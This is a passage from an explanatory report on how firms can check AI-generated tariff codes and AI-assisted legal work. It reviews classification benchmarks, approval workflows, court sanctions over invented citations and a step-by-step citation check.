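|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from customs rulings | GPT-5 | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| 200 from customs rulings | Llama 3.3, trained on other rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| 632 online listings | GPT-5 with product images | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| 632 online listings | GPT-5 agent with images and search | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| 632 online listings | Qwen3.6-plus in six fixed stages | 64.2% | Not tested |

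The products in the rulings are harder to classify than those in ordinary shipments, because importers tend to ask CBP about products they are unsure of. A language model wrote the descriptions from the rulings and could see the correct code, so it could have included a clue to the code or left out a fact needed to choose it.

For the online listings, two experts chose each code independently and a senior colleague settled disagreements. *HSCODECOMP* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version, reports a panel of 26 experts with more than five years' experience on average. Both versions compare the agent's 46.8% with 95% for human experts, but the main text of the 2025 paper does not explain how the researchers measured the human figure.

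Even the experts' answers are open to dispute. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the 226 products on which their system disagreed with the published six-digit code. They judged the system's code better supported in 96 cases and the published code better in 34. In another 83, they found that professionals could reasonably differ, and the remaining 13 had faulty data. If the 96 and the 13 are not counted as errors, the system's accuracy rises from 64.2% to 81.5%. The paper gives about 85.8%, which does not match its counts.

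That review probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is. The human expert saw another AI's verdict before deciding and may have anchored on it. Nobody reviewed the 406 products on which the system and the label agreed, although both could be wrong. Still, the 83 borderline cases are a warning that a second classifier's disagreement does not always mean the first made a mistake.

The vendor Harmonize.ai reports a much higher figure in *How We Measured 96.5% 10-digit HTS Accuracy*, with 193 correct codes for the 200 products from CBP's rulings. Its software could search 73,962 CBP rulings, and the company does not say that it removed the 200 containing the answers. The result may therefore show how well the software finds a known ruling, which is useful for familiar products but is little evidence of how well it would classify new ones.

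Models have improved greatly since these tests, so the strongest ones of late 2026 probably classify much better. A firm should measure the error rate on its own products through a blind re-review of a few hundred codes.

Some simple checks catch fewer errors than they appear to. Kim and colleagues restrict their model to codes that exist, which prevents it from inventing codes. But the agents that Yang and colleagues tested mostly chose real codes that were wrong for the product. Asking the same agent up to 16 times and taking the most common answer barely helped, so its errors were largely consistent.

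Letting an approver pick from a shortlist has a similar limit. In 21.7% of cases, the three codes that Zhang and colleagues' system proposed did not include the published six-digit code, so the approver needs to be able to search the whole tariff.

IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a policy institute brief, makes the stronger objection that verifying a code takes as much work as choosing one, so human review of AI's answers saves no labour. The brief concerns export controls, where it considers any error unacceptable. Import classification offers more shortcuts, such as a CBP ruling on a nearly identical product. But the objection is probably right for a new kind of product, so the firm should give its approver as much time as a full classification takes.

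### An approval flow for tariff codes

An importer can concentrate its reviewers on new codes and let software reuse the approved ones.

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Known product | Software reuses the approved code if the product and the tariff are unchanged | Nobody, apart from sample checks |
| New product | AI proposes a code and lists the facts it depends on | A classifier, after confirming those facts |
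| Expensive doubt | Two codes are plausible and the difference in duty is large | A second classifier, or CBP through a binding ruling |
| Filing | Fixed rules compare the code, value and origin with the approved records | A person, if anything differs |
| After filing | The firm re-checks a sample and corrects errors | The classifier and the broker |

A firm that declares 4,000 product lines a month would need 333 hours to check each one for five minutes. If 200 of the lines are new products, checking each of those for half an hour would take 100 hours and allow a much better check.

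Reusing a stored code is safe only while the product and the tariff stay the same. A supplier might replace an adhesive film with one that clings without adhesive but keep the same part number, so suppliers should have to report such changes. Zhang and colleagues note that the 2022 edition of the Harmonized System introduced heading 8524 for flat display modules, which now covers some displays that a classifier might have treated as phone parts. The next edition takes effect in January 2028, and firms will have to review their stored codes before then.

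*AI in Customs Brokerage*, from TariffLens, another software vendor, also proposes automatically accepting suggestions in which the AI has at least 95% confidence. That is too lenient for new products, because even if the scores are accurate, up to one code in 20 could be wrong, and each error would repeat with every shipment. Confidence may be more useful for showing reviewers what to check. For example, Kim and colleagues' model predicts a code one digit at a time and gives each possible digit a probability. For the phone film, a low probability for the chosen third digit, where 3919 and 3926 first differ, could prompt a reviewer to ask about the adhesive.

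A second classifier makes sense when a lot of money depends on which code is right, as with the films, where the duty under the two codes differs by $140,000 a year. The two classifiers should work independently, and neither should start from the duty they would like to pay.

**A binding ruling** moves the classification decision from the importer to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP). CBP's *The tariff classification of a personal assistant robot from Vietnam* (2025) concerned Ballie, a small ball on wheels with cameras, a projector and a microphone. CBP classified it under 8543.70.9860, which falls under a heading for electrical devices that the tariff does not name elsewhere. The importer should provide the ruling or its number when filing the entry. The ruling protects the importer only if the facts in the request were accurate, so an AI that drafts the request can undermine that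 protection by inventing a feature.

Correcting an error costs least when the firm finds it first. The firm can generally correct an entry summary electronically within 300 days of entry, as long as at least 15 days remain before *liquidation*, CBP's final calculation of the duty. After liquidation, an importer that disagrees with the classification has 180 days to file a protest, which can recover overpaid duty.

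An importer that underpaid duty can make a *prior disclosure*, which means reporting the violation before it knows of a formal investigation. For negligence or gross negligence, the penalty is then limited to interest on the unpaid duty, provided the importer also pays the duty itself. If the film importer had disclosed its error at the end of the year, with the duty unpaid for an average of six months, interest at 7% would have been about $4,900, compared with a maximum penalty of $280,000 for negligence without disclosure. Regular sample checks can therefore save a lot of money even when they happen too late to prevent the first wrong declaration.

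### Europe, and customs authorities' own AI

In the European Union, the person who lodges a declaration is responsible for its accuracy and completeness. Under the Union Customs Code, an agent that files in the importer's name is a direct representative, and the importer normally owes the duty. An agent that files in its own name on the importer's behalf is an indirect representative, and both owe the duty. The United Kingdom makes a similar distinction. An indirect representative that relies on an importer's AI-generated codes therefore risks its own money and has good reason to check them. Both systems also offer advance rulings on tariff codes, which normally last three years.

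Customs authorities use AI as well. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work for China's customs service, describe a model that other researchers built with the Korea Customs Service. The model suggests tariff codes and finds earlier rulings to support them. Across 925 difficult categories, its top three suggestions included the right code 93.9% of the time. In August 2026, Law360's *White House Aims Customs AI Tool At Chinese Tariff Evasion* reported that American officials were developing an AI tool to detect goods imported under a false origin.

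Such tools make a repeated error more likely to be found, because they can compare thousands of declarations for similar goods. They will also flag correct declarations. For example, a tool might screen a million declarations, of which 1% are wrong. If it flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, it will flag 8,000 wrong declarations and 49,500 correct ones, so about six in seven flagged declarations will be correct. Customs officers then face the same approval problem as importers, and a firm that kept the supplier's letter about the adhesive can help them clear its goods quickly.

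## What must a lawyer check before AI-assisted legal work is used?

Before filing a brief, whether or not AI helped write it, a lawyer must open every court decision and statute the brief cites (its *authorities*) and confirm that each one supports the argument. There is no equally precise rule for contracts and legal advice, although errors in them can be harder to notice and undo.

| | Court filing | Contract or settlement | Legal advice |
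|---|---|---|---|
| Commit point | The lawyer files it | The firm signs or otherwise accepts | The business acts on it |
| Who signs | A lawyer in the case | Someone with authority to bind the firm | Often nobody, though a lawyer sends it |
| What the signature certifies | The signer made reasonable inquiries and the legal arguments have a basis | The firm agrees to the terms, even if nobody read them | Nothing formal, but the lawyer owes the client competent work |
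| Who might notice an error | The opponent or the judge | The other side, which may profit from it | Perhaps nobody until there is a dispute |
| Can the firm undo it? | Usually, by withdrawing or correcting the filing, though penalties may follow | Rarely, unless the other side agrees | Only before the business acts |

### What a signature on a court filing means

Rule 11(a), reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, requires at least one lawyer to sign every written motion in American federal courts, or the party to sign if it has no lawyer. Under Rule 11(b), the signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the signer believes existing law, or a serious case for changing it, supports the legal arguments. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without considering what their signature means.

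The best-known breach is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the filing without reading any of the cases. The opposing lawyer and the court could not find seven of the cases ChatGPT had supplied. When the judge ordered the lawyer who had used ChatGPT to produce them, he asked ChatGPT to summarise them. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

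The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) explains how lawyers' existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality, supervision and honesty towards courts, apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries against a small set of contracts and found them accurate need not read every contract in a larger set. The opinion is only guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules.

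Courts do not allow such sampling for citations. In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, decided in July 2026, a California lawyer's office required "human verification of all outputs using primary sources". The lawyer added AI-supplied quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial and asked a paralegal to verify them, but she thought he had already done so. Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) reports the appeals court's view that relying on the paralegal would have been wrong even without the misunderstanding. The State Bar's guidance requires a lawyer to review the output, and lawyers must read the cases they cite. The court added that the lawyer should have been suspicious of the quotations, because they stated exactly what he wanted to prove and he had not found them when he researched the same issue earlier. He had to pay $1,500.

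Some 2026 rules apply whether or not a lawyer used AI. One American state changed its court rules to require that filings include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief whose author denied using AI to write that part. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court did not determine where the cases came from. The court removed the cases and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

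### The English duty to check

In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with two cases together. In the first, a junior barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council. She denied using AI. A judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the second, a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge considering the application.

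In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it to advise clients or address a court. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures to ensure their lawyers comply, and the court may ask in future cases what they did. The court rejected a tribunal's suggestion that instructing an AI not to answer when unsure would materially reduce the risk.

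A public reprimand alone will rarely be enough. Penalties range from paying the other side's costs to contempt proceedings. The court found grounds to consider contempt proceedings against the barrister but did not start them, partly because she was so inexperienced. It referred her and both solicitors to their regulators.

AI can also enter a lawyer's work unnoticed, since search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. In November 2026 a senior prosecutor had to explain a non-existent precedent to the High Court. The precedent came from such an answer, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A firm that checks only the drafts its lawyers declare as AI-assisted would miss such an error.

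### How often courts find invented citations

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334.

The number of new cases is now falling. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI for most of the decline and thinks the total is small, all things considered. Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

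The database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses errors that nobody noticed. Because it covers only court proceedings, it also misses an AI's mistake in a contract or client memo unless the mistake ends up in a lawsuit and a judge comments on it.

### Two firms that already had a policy

Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware law firm, had required since July 2025 that an experienced lawyer review AI output for accuracy. More than 200 employees had completed the firm's training. Richard Rollo, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, used an AI search tool to help draft and condense a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief in January 2026 without verifying the authorities himself.

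The opposing lawyers found invented quotations. Rollo's correction the next day removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. One decision about using company money for personal benefit was still cited to support a general statement about managers' financial interests. In her July order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026) wrote that a lawyer cannot meet the duty to check by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program".

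In November the judge ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally. She did not sanction the firm, which would normally have shared responsibility, because of its policy and training. That is fair to a firm that tried to prevent the error, but it also means a firm can avoid sanctions because of its policy even when the policy fails to stop its lawyers from filing bad briefs for clients.

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's leading firms, had a similar failure in April 2026. Its policy required lawyers to verify AI material rigorously, Legal Cheek reports, but its emergency motion in a bankruptcy case misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and cited a case that did not exist. The firm told the court that its lawyers had not followed the policy. According to PYMNTS, a second internal review also missed the errors, and the opposing law firm found them.

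Both policies set the right requirement, but neither seems to have stopped an unchecked document from reaching the court. A firm can make its policy harder to ignore by filing every document only through one system, which blocks any brief with a citation that no lawyer has signed off on. Emergency motions should go through the same system, because haste makes errors more likely.

### Better tools and the errors that remain

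Legal research tools that search real databases before they answer still make mistakes. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading products. The errors included both false statements and real sources cited for claims they did not support. The tests date from 2024, and today's tools are probably much better.

Hicks reports on newer tests by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. These errors are harder to spot than an invented case because every citation leads to a real document.

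Small error rates also add up over a long brief. If each of 30 citations has a 1% chance of being wrong, the brief has a 26% chance of containing at least one error. At 0.1%, the chance is 3%, so a firm that files 1,000 such briefs a year would file about 30 with an error. A lawyer who knows only that the tool is right 99.9% of the time has not made the inquiry into the case that they certify by signing.

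### Checking a citation, step by step

| Step | What the lawyer does | An error this would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Open the authority | Find it in an official or reputable database and match the name, court, date and number | The first invented case in *Ayinde* had the number of a real case about a charity's business rates |
| Confirm what it says | Find the passage, compare any quotation word for word and read enough to see what the court decided | The corrected *Leiske* brief cited a real case for a principle it does not contain |
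| Confirm that it is still good law | Look up later decisions in a *citator*, a service that tracks whether courts have overturned or weakened a case | Harvey's tests found AI-written briefs that relied on decisions a court had set aside |
| Record the check | Enter the lawyer's name, the date and the page relied on | In *Del Biaggio*, the paralegal thought the lawyer had already checked |

Software can do much of the first step. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free service that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database. The service may fail to find a genuine citation. It may also find a citation that belongs to a different case from the one named in the brief, as in *Ayinde*, so the lawyer has to compare the case names too. Software is also better than a tired person at comparing quotations word for word.

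Reading the sources takes the most time, and statutes need to be read as much as cases do. The *Ayinde* claim stated that the law "requires" a council to house someone during a review, but the statute says that the council "may" do so. Checking only that the cited cases exist would not reveal that mistake.

The record of checks should apply to only one version of the brief. In *Del Biaggio*, the paralegal verified a draft before the lawyer added the false quotations. If the filing system automatically marked new or changed citations as unchecked, it could hold the brief until a lawyer had read the new material.

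These four steps test only what the brief contains. A lawyer who knows the case must also check for anything the AI left out, such as a decision that favours the other side or the client's best argument from an earlier hearing.

### When a colleague should repeat the check

A second check by a colleague is most useful for the few authorities that decide the case and for work that a lawyer wrote in a hurry. If the argument depends on five of the 30 citations and each takes 15 minutes to check, the colleague needs 75 minutes. The colleague should read the authorities without the first lawyer's notes, to avoid repeating any mistake in them.

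The second lawyer also needs time and a definite task. In a Delaware federal case, a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute that contained authorities invented by AI. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found all three lawyers in breach of professional rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on the two others but not the local lawyer. The local lawyer's involvement had not protected the court or the client. In the £89.4 million English claim, the solicitor's side said that a barrister had seen the papers and advised against the application without pointing out the fake cases. A lawyer who is asked whether an application is wise may not check whether its citations exist.

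A firm can measure what share of errors its checkers catch by planting some in old or made-up briefs. It should not plant them in live drafts, because a fake citation could end up in court.

### A playbook for contracts

A signature on a contract usually binds the firm even if nobody read the terms, and an email may count as a signature. In *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), an English court held that a solicitor's automatic email footer was a signature on a settlement involving land. The firm should therefore prevent an AI agent that negotiates by email from sending an acceptance. It should also mark its drafts as not binding until a named person signs, especially since courts may hold it to what its software tells people, as happened to Air Canada. The lawyer also needs the client's consent to a settlement, because the client decides whether to end the case.

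Many contracts are routine enough for a *playbook*, a list of the terms a firm will accept. Suppose a company buys software for $200,000 a year and the supplier returns the contract with changes.

| Changed clause | What the AI may accept | What goes to a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Time to pay | 30 to 60 days | Anything else |
| Length of confidentiality | Two to five years | Anything else |
| Governing law | Three listed jurisdictions | Any other |
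| Liability, meaning how much each side can owe the other | Nothing | Every change |
| Indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses | Nothing | Every change |
| Price | Nothing | Every change, with the budget holder's approval |

A supplier can change its liability without editing the liability clause. Suppose that clause caps the supplier's liability at one year's "Fees", and the $200,000 consists of $120,000 for the software and $80,000 for support. If the supplier redefines "Fees" to exclude support, the cap falls by $80,000. The playbook should therefore also require a lawyer to review any change to a definition used in the liability, indemnity or price clauses, and any new clause that overrides others.

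Ordinary comparison software should find changes to the contract, because an AI's summary may omit one. The lawyer then approves the exact final text, and someone whose signing authority covers the contract signs it. Concessions that are acceptable individually can add up to a poor contract, so the firm might let the AI make at most three before a lawyer reads the whole document.

If the company handles 200 contracts a month and a lawyer needs 40 minutes for each, reviewing them all takes 133 hours. If the playbook requires a lawyer to review only 60, and the lawyer also reads a random 10 of the others, the work takes 47 hours. The sample shows whether the playbook is letting through terms a lawyer would refuse.

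### Advice on which a business acts

No opponent checks legal advice for mistakes. Suppose a manager asks whether the company may leave a supply contract that costs $50,000 a month. Working only from the original contract, AI drafts a memo saying that 30 days' notice is enough, but a later amendment raised the notice period to six months. If the company stops paying after one month, it could owe $250,000 for the other five. Checking the memo's citations might not reveal the error, because every authority could be genuine and correctly described.

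The lawyer therefore has to check the facts as well as the law before sending the memo. It helps to state in the first lines what the advice assumes, for example that nobody has amended the contract since 2024, so that a manager who remembers an amendment can object before acting. The lawyer should also date the memo and state when the business needs to ask again.

Managers create a further risk when they put legal questions to an AI instead of a lawyer. Van Ness Feldman's *AI in the Courtroom and the Boardroom* (2026) cites *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, a Delaware contract case decided in March 2026, to warn that employees' questions to an AI, and its answers, may become damaging evidence. *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) adds that such exchanges may lack legal privilege, which keeps many communications between lawyers and clients out of court. A firm should tell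 its managers to take legal questions to its lawyers, who can choose a suitable tool and check the answer.

### Is the checking worth the time?

Suppose a brief takes 30 hours without AI and 12 hours with it, before anyone checks the citations. If the brief cites 30 authorities and each takes 15 minutes to read, checking them adds 7.5 hours, for a total of 19.5. AI still saves more than a third of the time, although checking uses up about two-fifths of the initial saving.

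At $300 an hour, the check costs $2,250. If 26% of such briefs contain a wrong citation and the check keeps nine in ten of these from reaching the court, it pays for itself when a bad brief costs more than about $9,600. If AI improves and only 3% of briefs contain a wrong citation, that break-even cost rises to about $85,000. Fines like those in the 2026 cases are far too small to justify the check alone. The larger losses are a weakened case, a referral to a regulator and the time the opponent and the court spend looking for decisions that do not exist.

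As AI improves, some firms may find that reading every case costs them more than it saves. They must still read them, because the duty protects the court and the other side as well as the firm. If courts someday let tested software replace a lawyer's reading for minor citations, this comparison of costs and savings could support the change.

Under Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time spent checking but not for the hours that AI saved. The client in this example would pay for 19.5 hours instead of 30. Lawyers can reduce the bill further by citing fewer authorities. A brief with 15 well-chosen authorities takes half as long to check as one with 30 and gives the judge less to read.
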